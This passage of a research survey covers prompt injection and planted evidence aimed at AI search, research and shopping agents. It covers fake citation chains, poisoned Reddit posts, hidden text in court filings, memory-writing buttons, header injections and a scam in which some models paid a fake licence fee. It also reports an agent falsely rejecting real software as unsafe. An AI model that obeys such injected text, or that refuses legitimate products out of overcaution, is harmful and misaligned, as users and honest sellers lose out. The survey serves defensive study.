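The caution prompt helped Kimi K3 and Opus considerably but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten models, agents looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, honest page in about 2% of runs without the prompt and 17% with it. The share of such runs was the same at all three levels, but the agents still recommended the brand more often when it had apparent support.

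Bi and colleagues conclude that such checks rarely lead to correction, but their figures, though from a tiny sample, suggest that the bigger obstacle was that agents rarely made a proper check. With the caution prompt, an agent first accepted the brand and then checked it properly in only 23 runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those.

Reasoning lowered the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points on the two models that Bi and colleagues tested with and without it. In Luo and Chen's experiment, reasoning raised the rate by 9 and 18 points on two other models. The results might differ because Bi and colleagues' agents could look for more evidence, whereas Luo and Chen's could only reason about the pages they were given, but nobody has compared the two conditions on the same model.

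### Partial success

An attack can influence an answer without getting the brand recommended. Chen and colleagues had a judge rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim, then subtracted the rating of the same model's clean answer. They call an increase of at least 0.3 a silent shift if the answer did not recommend the brand. On the judge's scale, an answer that mentions the brand neutrally scores 0.25, and one that presents it as a serious option with some hedging scores 0.5.

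Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the failed citation chains, 8.8% of the failed attempts at apparent agreement and 2.5% of the failed hidden instructions. Some of these shifts must be ordinary variation between two runs. The hidden instructions moved failed answers slightly away from the attacker's aim on average, so their 2.5% roughly estimates that variation. Most of the 15.0% would then be a real effect. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended a brand, had eight silent shifts in 264 cases.

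Models also overrated the credibility of their own manipulated answers. When attacks on consumer-technology questions succeeded, the models gave their answers an average credibility of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside judge that was not told about the attack gave them 0.30. Asking an agent to review its own answer is therefore a weak safeguard, though the low outside score suggests that a careful reader might notice something wrong.

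### Defences that depend on the model

Chen and colleagues tested two changes to the agent on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was a prompt, based on OWASP's guidance, that told the agent to examine its sources, confirm claims in two or three independent places and watch for injected instructions. The second ran the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal AI agents, with nearly default settings. The table gives success rates in percent over all six attacks.

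| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

With the prompt, hidden text and misleading summaries, which had rarely succeeded before, no longer worked on any of the three models. But the citation chain still succeeded 68.2% of the time on Gemini, compared with 65.9% without the prompt. Requiring two or three independent sources offers little protection when the attacker supplies three that look independent.

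OpenClaw reduced the overall rate on two models, but on Gemini it raised the success rate of a single false authority from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not isolate which part of OpenClaw was responsible. The result means that a safety score for a model tested on its own may not hold once a company builds the model into a product.

### Rejecting honest products

An agent could avoid every fake brand by recommending only familiar ones, but it would then overlook new and small companies that users might want. Chen and colleagues encountered this error in a smaller test of "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. Recommending a bad skill can do immediate damage because the agent may supply the command that installs it.

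The test used ten high-stakes requests for OpenClaw skills, for tasks such as payroll and trading. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although both are real. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. When three planted sources recommended an invented skill, Sonnet rejected the skill every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the command to install it.

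GPT-5.4-mini was almost immune in the main experiment, but its resistance did not carry over to a newer kind of product. It also accepted 17 of 18 invented skills in a test across three systems, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Sonnet did not reject unfamiliar software across the board. It made no false rejections in 11 clean requests about another agent system and ordinary developer tools. When four OpenClaw requests were reworded so that the agent would only read information, it stopped rejecting the product but still withheld a useful answer in three. These samples are very small, and they mostly show that an agent with a 0% attack rate can still be seriously unhelpful.

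Other defences against false evidence have the same problem. Luo and Chen tried two consensus-based filters, and both reduced fakes only by suppressing between 52% and 79% of legitimate recommendations. In Bi and colleagues' test, the caution prompt made the answers of all ten models less useful, although the loss was at most 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also made the agents process about a quarter more text. These defences can hurt an honest product even when there is no attack. The brand that Claude Opus dropped suffered a related harm, but in that case the model was reacting to an injected instruction.

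In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that keeps suspicious pages from reaching the model, with a threshold set to wrongly remove no more than 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. At a 0.5% error rate, an agent that considers 50 clean pages per report would lose at least one of them in about 22% of reports, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The loss seldom matters to the reader, but it matters to the business whose page is removed, especially if the filter removes it every time.

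### The same few pages

The SearchGEO attacker has to create pages and get them to the top of the search results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) studies the easier route of adding text to one of the many pages that already rank well and accept posts from anyone, such as Reddit discussions. If research agents keep reading the same discussion, one comment could reach many users who asked different questions.

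The researchers asked five research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling an internet contract, brunch in Detroit and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open systems whose searches the researchers could record. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of what these systems retrieved, and Reddit supplied most of them. For each system, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for more than one question. One YouTube page appeared for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

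The other two agents were commercial, so the researchers could see only the pages the agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those by OpenAI Deep Research. In Luo and Chen's collection of Chinese search results, the first result was a user-written page for 52% of product queries, which suggests the pattern is wider.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack by intercepting the search results on their way to the three open systems, without changing the live web. They chose the user-written page that each system retrieved most often for a topic and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. The table shows the outcome as a percentage of runs.

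| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 61 | 76 | 57 |
| Report cited the page | 61 | 55 | 34 |
| Report named the invented product | 31 | 37 | 22 |
| Report named the product, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 51 | 49 | 38 |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the text in 38% to 51% of cases. In the detailed results, that range is how often reports named the product once the agent had retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the altered page and 22% to 37% named the product. Altering the three most common pages instead of one raised the share naming the product to between 33% and 46%.

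The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. When the agent retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%. For muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, the agents almost never returned to the same user-written pages, so an attacker had almost no pages to target.

The experiment's design favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the target pages from the systems' own earlier searches, whereas an outsider would have to guess the pages by using a search engine. They also added the 13 words to the short summary under the search result, as if the search engine had chosen to quote the new comment. A second test avoided that assumption by adding about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit discussions on up to three pages. The product then appeared in 18% to 31% of all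 reports, although the added text was at most 4% of what the agents had retrieved.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model by late 2026. The findings about which pages agents retrieve depend partly on the search engine, so they may stay accurate longer than the findings about how often the model accepted the pages' claims.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying such manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions based on real posts from related communities. The agent retrieved the altered page in 21.5% of cases and recommended a compound that doesn't exist in 10%. That rate is lower than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied, but it is still alarming for medical advice.

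### Blocking and filtering user-written pages

Blocking all the main user-written sites would stop this attack, but Zhang and colleagues say it makes the reports worse. When they blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, the average quality score from an automatic judge fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system did not search for replacements.

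The researchers reply that the judge's scores mostly reflect good writing and would hardly change if first-hand experience were missing. That is plausible, since someone looking for brunch in Detroit may want to hear from people who have eaten there. But they did not ask human readers to compare the reports, so we don't know how much is lost. A fixed list of sites would also miss smaller forums that anyone can edit.

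They also tried to detect the planted text by measuring how predictable it was to a language model. Such filters can catch the near-gibberish that some optimised attacks produce. Here the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments, so a filter that removed unusual wording would have deleted real people's advice and kept the advertisement. Removing the most predictable text instead would not have helped much, because the two kinds of text were too similar in predictability.

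A third defence was to check the finished report for manipulation. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions within the same topic resembled each other. This comparison is weak, since answers to the same question should be more alike anyway. A fairer test would compare the manipulated report with a second clean report on the same question. But this kind of check is unlikely to work in practice, because the attack changes only a sentence or two and a real user has no clean report for comparison.

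### Reaching the agent

Laboratory success rates apply on the web only when the search retrieves the injected text. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that injected text was never retrieved from 11 standard document collections unless it had been adapted to the search system, which made retrieval nearly certain. The unadapted text was unrelated to the users' questions. A seller has an easier task, because a page about stacking chairs is already relevant to a search for them.

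The product-search experiment by Yin and colleagues is closer to that case. The fixed instruction lost about two thirds of its success when it had to get through retrieval. The researchers also tested six other published attacks. On average, retrieval filtered out about a fifth of the altered descriptions that had started in tenth place.

Three attacks that used machine-optimised strings succeeded less than 2% of the time on average. They did almost as badly when the researchers guaranteed that the description would be found, so retrieval was not the main reason. Even then, the reranker nearly always left the description outside the top five. One attack written by a language model did slightly better with retrieval (54%) than without it (about 50%), because its text matched the shopper's query well. Search is therefore an obstacle for crude instructions but can help text that reads like a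 relevant product description, which was also the kind that did best in SearchGEO.

An attack that needs several pages has to get each of them found. Suppose each of three planted pages has an independent 30% chance of reaching an agent that uses Gemini 3 Flash. The agent would then see exactly one of them 44.1% of the time, two 18.9% of the time and all three 2.7% of the time. Applying the success rates for one, two and three different sources gives:

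0.441 × 39% + 0.189 × 55% + 0.027 × 77% ≈ 30%

The attacker's overall rate would be about 30% instead of the 77% measured in the laboratory. The 30% chance of being found is invented, and real pages that target the same query may rise and fall together in search rankings, but the calculation shows how much the result can depend on assuming perfect placement.

Placement within the search results may also matter. In Luo and Chen's test, the single altered page fooled models in up to 27% of cases when it was the first result, but such a page did so in only 1% to 4% of cases across six models when it was further down the list. Chen and colleagues planted three results and found no significant difference on Gemini 3 Flash between placing them at the top, middle or bottom. A lone page may need to come first, while three pages that agree are perhaps hard to overlook anywhere in the list.

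Planted pages can reach commercial assistants. In March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on China Central Television invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Luo and Chen report that the commercial operators exposed by the programme could do this within hours. A television demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, because viewers see the attempts that worked.

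## Attempts found on live websites and in real documents

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published one of the first large counts of prompt injections on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on a few known patterns, then reviewed the matches by hand and discarded more than half. Many of these were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem in its own search of Common Crawl.

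The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. The study's full total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts also includes results from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those services only for pages that matched their phrases, so the extra results provide more examples but don't show how common injections are.

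About one in 1,400 résumés from hireEZ contained instructions, roughly 90 times the rate for web pages. The ratio is very approximate because the two studies searched in different ways, but a large gap makes sense. Job applicants can expect a model to read their résumés and help decide the outcome, while most website owners have no such decision to influence.

Much of the injected text on the web is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections that differed by only a few words into templates, and 54 templates covered 95% of the injections. One template, an instruction for the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the study. A single operator or shared server software could explain this, though the researchers found no evidence of coordination.

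The injections also tend to stay in place. About two thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so the number may have grown since the October 2025 snapshot.

### What the injections are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. Some have more than one, so the rows overlap.

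| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive injections are requests for garbage output, such as random numbers. Their usual target seems to be a scraper, a program that copies content from websites, so a site owner may well see them as self-defence, although the researchers class them as offensive. Google's researchers likewise mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

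Only about one in ten injections was meant to manipulate reputation. Of these, 1,040 were meant to promote a product or other content, 542 to make the model cite a source, 502 to get a positive review, 346 to plant links and 48 to promote a job candidate. These counts also overlap, because some injections had more than one aim.

Counting injections overstates how many people were behind them. One website put the same demand for citations on 540 pages, more than a third of the 1,521. The product promotions came from only 35 hosts, and the requests for positive reviews came from 85.

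The figure of 48 doesn't show what happens in hiring, because most résumés are sent directly to employers, not posted publicly. Such a search would also miss most papers under review. The arXiv manuscripts with hidden prompts were an exception because their authors had posted them publicly.

Website operators wrote 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and other user posts. The search therefore found little sign of the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated on research agents, in which a stranger adds text to somebody else's page. But Common Crawl has few social media pages, and the search would have missed the text used in that attack.

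Some real attempts target an evaluating agent. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes the first case the team had seen of a website trying to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

### Plain text and structured pages

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections the team had found. They chose 100 distinct injections at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers inspected every answer.

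| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, the code plus technical data from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, while the larger open models and the commercial ones followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

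The researchers attribute this to the page's code, which reveals the injection. Most injections in their collection were invisible to human visitors, and the code shows how they were hidden, for example as white text on a white background or inside a programmer's comment. Software that reduces the page to plain text removes those clues, so the hidden sentence looks like any other. Developers still have a reason to use plain text, because it is much shorter.

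The failures don't explain the gap. They happened because the code of some pages was too long for some models, and without those trials the rate is still only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. One possible cause is that a snapshot of what a browser displays omits some of the hidden text, in which case the model had no hidden instruction to follow. Another is that HTML surrounds the hidden text with thousands of words of code, which may weaken its effect. One could separate these causes by giving a model the same plain text with and without a label on the hidden sentence.

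The models only wrote summaries and didn't have to rank or choose anything, so these results don't show an effect on decisions. The sample also covered all kinds of injection, most of them crude, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how well a carefully written product promotion could work on a shopping assistant.

The two commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials, and the small models did so in 5% of theirs. In six cases a model warned about the instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

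### Planted evidence with no instruction

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because a phrase search can only find text that resembles phrases already on its list. The search can miss injections in other languages, disguised wording, text inside images, and pages that a website shows only to particular AI agents.

Searching for a list of phrases also misses data injection almost entirely, because it can't distinguish Corran's false delivery time from an honest supplier's true one. It would have missed the fake reviews of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker for the same reason.

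Searching for hidden text of any kind works better, and in résumés it found mostly keywords. There is no comparable count for the web, and the method can't detect false claims in visible text.

Many of the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues searched for were direct orders to replace the model's task, so the search was bound to return injections of that kind. Their finding that 99% of the injections tried to replace the task outright is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that attackers rely on direct orders instead of subtle persuasion. In the SearchGEO experiment, hidden instructions almost never worked, while planted sources that supported one another often did. If that holds on the live web, this count leaves out the most effective kind of manipulation.

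### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a marketing technique it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a button on its website for summarising the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

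Many assistants now store the user's preferences between conversations. If the assistant saves the company's line with them, it may treat the line as something the user wanted. When the user asks for a recommendation weeks later, the assistant could favour the company, and the user may have forgotten clicking the button.

Microsoft researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. The makers of free tools for creating the buttons advertise them as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers.

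This attack differs from the others because the text behind the button arrives as a message from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Corran's hidden sentence arrives as part of a web page, so a model could in principle be trained to treat it as untrusted. There would be no obvious reason for a model to ignore the button's text, even if it ignored every instruction in a document.

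Microsoft demonstrated the first step with an invented website, which the assistant's memory afterwards listed as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked the real buttons or whether any assistant's later recommendations changed. Its account of a finance chief who spends millions on the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

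The 31 companies are still good evidence that ordinary businesses will try this, because all their prompts sought a commercial advantage. The other scans mostly found pranks and objections to scraping.

### Messages in HTTP headers

Before sending a page, a web server sends lines of technical information called HTTP headers. Browsers use them but don't display them. The software that fetches pages for an AI agent may pass them on to the model, so a website can use a header to address agents without human visitors noticing.

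More than half of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' study were in headers, on about 1,640 hosts. A newer scan suggests that header injection is less common than these figures imply. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), published in October, covered 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September collection. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. She found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems, but 7,271 of them only pointed agents to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks.

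The two results are compatible. Khodayari and colleagues found injections of any kind on only 285 hosts in Common Crawl, so the great majority of their 1,640 hosts must have come from the two specialised search engines. Signals Corps also checked the description files a week later and found an injection attempt in the files of two of the 113,457 sites it read.

Andrews tested three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a programming agent. The models encountered her test headers during everyday jobs, such as checking whether a site was online, but did not act on them by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. It's debatable whether that counts as a successful attack, since the user had given the site permission. The test involved no ranking or recommendation, and Andrews does not report that any of the 30 real attempts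 changed an agent's decision.

She also found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. A site that can tell agents from people could send them different pages. A supplier could then show a school's agent a delivery time that nobody at the school would see, even if they opened the same page.

### A fake licence and a fake website

Researchers at Zscaler, another company that sells security products, found two scams aimed partly at AI agents. They describe the scams in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the trade press covered in July 2026.

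One website posed as documentation for a piece of software. Hidden text on the site told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix a programming error and explained how to pay. The site also showed the payment options to human programmers. Zscaler built an agent with a simulated payment tool and no spending limit, ran it on 26 models and had it read the page. Four of the models made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.

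There is no evidence that a real agent ever paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier schemes.

The other scheme used a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text told models to treat the imitation as the official site and rank it first in searches for DeBank. This is a real example of what Corran did, with a more harmful purpose.

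Zscaler asked agents running on the same 26 models which websites they could trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the agents also received the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was supplied with other sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

The results of both tests come from a closed test environment, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". Zscaler also did not report a run of the DeBank test without the hidden instruction. The fake site copied DeBank's name, and its code listed DeBank's real address as the publisher, so a model might have been fooled even without the instruction. With only one or two of the 26 models deceived, it's impossible to say whether the instruction contributed anything.

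The result with the real site is more useful because a model can assess a suspicious page much more easily when it has a genuine one for comparison, and an agent's developer can sometimes provide one. This wouldn't help with Corran, since no genuine Corran exists.

### Hidden text in court filings

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company in Connecticut, filed a motion containing tiny white text on a white background. The text told any AI model reading the document to agree with the motion and to work towards reversing an earlier ruling against him. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes at length from the court's 6 August decision, which gives the full wording of the hidden text.

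The judge, Walter Spader, was reading the filings on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, including a greeting in which he hoped the reader couldn't see it. At the hearing, Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, and that the later messages were a joke.

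The text asked for a favourable ruling instead of a harmless sign of AI use, so the audit defence has the same weakness as the claim that hidden prompts in scientific papers were traps for lazy reviewers. Spader rejected the defence and took away Elliott's right to file documents electronically. Elliott must now file on paper at the clerk's office, but the lawsuit can continue. Spader found no earlier American decision on such conduct, according to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha.

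The hidden text had no known effect on the case. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), the court does not use AI. The opposing lawyers might have used it, and Harris Beach Murtha notes that lawyers now routinely run the other side's documents through AI tools. A distorted summary could lead lawyers to overlook a weak argument.

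Earlier in 2026, a Brazilian labour court's AI tool flagged an instruction hidden in a filing. Two lawyers had concealed the text, which asked for only superficial scrutiny of the filing, and they were fined about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

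## Asking or training the model to ignore injected instructions

The easiest defence is to warn the model. The developer of the school's purchasing agent could warn it in its standing instructions that suppliers' pages may contain requests addressed to AI systems, and tell it not to act on them. In 2022, a warning like this did not stop GPT-3 from following Riley Goodside's trick text. Warnings work better on recent models, but their effect is uneven. In Zhou and colleagues' test on scientific papers, a warned model found nearly all the hidden instructions but still inflated a quarter of the scores.

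The model processes the warning together with Corran's sentence, and nothing in the software guarantees that it will follow the warning. The developer also has to write the warning before seeing the attack, while Corran can choose the wording of the sentence afterwards.

### Markers and ranks

Developers can help the model ignore injected instructions by marking the untrusted text. The software puts a marker before and after Corran's page, and the developer tells the model in its standing instructions to assess everything between the markers and never treat it as an order. An attacker may try to imitate the closing marker so that the rest of the page seems to come from the developer. This is harder if the marker changes with every request.

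Marking also has to cover everything the agent takes in, including images. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test from StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark for shopping agents, in which researchers altered a product's image but left the text, ratings and page layout unchanged. The agent's selection rate for that product rose from 10% to 77%.

Warnings and markers work only if the model has learned to respect them, so developers also train models to prioritize instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* in April 2024. In their ranking, the developer's instructions come first, the user's second, and text from third parties, such as web pages, last.

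The training uses examples in which a lower-ranked source conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For the chair comparison, an example would contain the developer's instructions, the school's request and three suppliers' pages, one of which includes Corran's sentence. The correct output is the ranking the model would have produced without that sentence. Further training makes such outputs more likely. The examples also have to include lower-ranked requests that the model should follow, such as a user asking for a shorter answer, because otherwise the model would learn to refuse too much.

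Rijo's summary is that "Ranking is a preference, not a partition." The model has learned from examples which text to obey, and it may misjudge text unlike any of them. It is also hard for a model to produce the ranking it would have given without the injected sentence, and it can fail to do so even when it doesn't obey that sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in this way in the earbud experiment, where it penalised the brand that the injected instruction tried to promote.

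### What the developers' tests measure

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is unusually detailed. One of its tests is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models. The attacks are meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

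The table gives the chance, in percent, that an attacker has succeeded at least once.

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's injection filters. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mainly in scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble the work of a search or shopping agent, its rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

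Anthropic also tested its models against attacks tuned to the test scenarios. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. For the browser test, Anthropic first developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used reasoning and ran without the special filters.

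| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 2.3%, 4 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.6%, 10 of 110 | 2.1%, 7 of 110 | 0.3%, 2 of 110 |

Fable 5.1's coding figures mostly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes a request to that model when a filter suspects it involves hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid answers. In the second, it handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test and never followed the injection.

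That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Gray Swan also trained the original Shade attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

OpenAI's published scores show a wide gap between direct and indirect attacks. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones. An evaluating agent mainly faces indirect attacks, where the score implies a 2.87% failure rate. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that an earlier model also failed rarely on direct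 attacks and more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. OpenAI and Anthropic use different attacks and scenarios, so their percentages can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

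The benchmark's choice of harms is a more serious limit for anyone who relies on AI rankings. Gray Swan's benchmark counts leaked data and stolen money, which a model can learn to recognise as dangerous no matter who asks for them. Ranking Corran's chairs first is normal for a purchasing agent, and is wrong here only because injected text prompted it. A model could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still be vulnerable to an inconspicuous injected request to change a ranking.

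StakeBench comes closer to that situation. Rijo reports that it ran 3,168 attacks on two web agents and that the indirect ones succeeded between 42% and 68% of the time. In some cases the shopper still received an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller lost out. A test that measured only harm to the user would have missed those cases.

### Many attempts

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

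1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 45% with 200 attempts and passes 50% at 231. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is the chance of success for a single attempt, 24 attempts would be enough to pass 50%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Anthropic's results don't fit it. On the first coding test, 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. With 200 independent attempts per scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but only seven had one. For Fable 5.1, where 9.3% of attempts succeeded, the formula predicts at least one success in every scenario, but nine had none.

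The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the chance per attempt is 3% in a tenth of scenarios and zero in the rest. The average is still 0.3%, but after a hundred attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 9.5% of them (0.1 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.095), and more attempts can never raise that above 10%. Repeating nearly the same text on the same model has a similar effect, since an attempt that failed once will probably fail again.

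Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured with fixed attacks is too low. But a defender who notices the first few attempts can block the rest. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality for this reason, and because real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent.

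That argument is stronger for a company's private coding agent than for a shopping assistant. Corran can use the same public assistant as its customers and question it all day from an ordinary account without alerting the school. Wording that works on one copy of the model will probably work on many others, because they are all the same model. Corran can therefore do the testing that matters before any buyer's agent has read the page.

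The expected harm to rankings doesn't depend on whether the attack's successes are independent. If 20,000 agents read Corran's page and each has a 0.3% chance of obeying it, Corran gains 60 rankings on average, whether the successes are scattered or all fall on one type of question. Whether 60 is a lot depends on how many chairs a good ranking sells, but the injected sentence takes almost no effort to write.

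### Attackers who adapt

Researchers have often reported that attacks almost never succeed against a new defence, based on tests with attacks that existed before the defence did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attacks designed to get round them. The defences covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, and included warnings, special training and filters. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to study a defence after the defender has committed to it.

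Public competitions have produced similar results with leading models. In one early Gray Swan contest, participants attacked agents in 44 realistic scenarios and broke nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts, according to Towards AI. Attacks that gave the agent a conflicting objective, the category closest to goal hijacking, succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 17.1% for attempts to extract confidential information.

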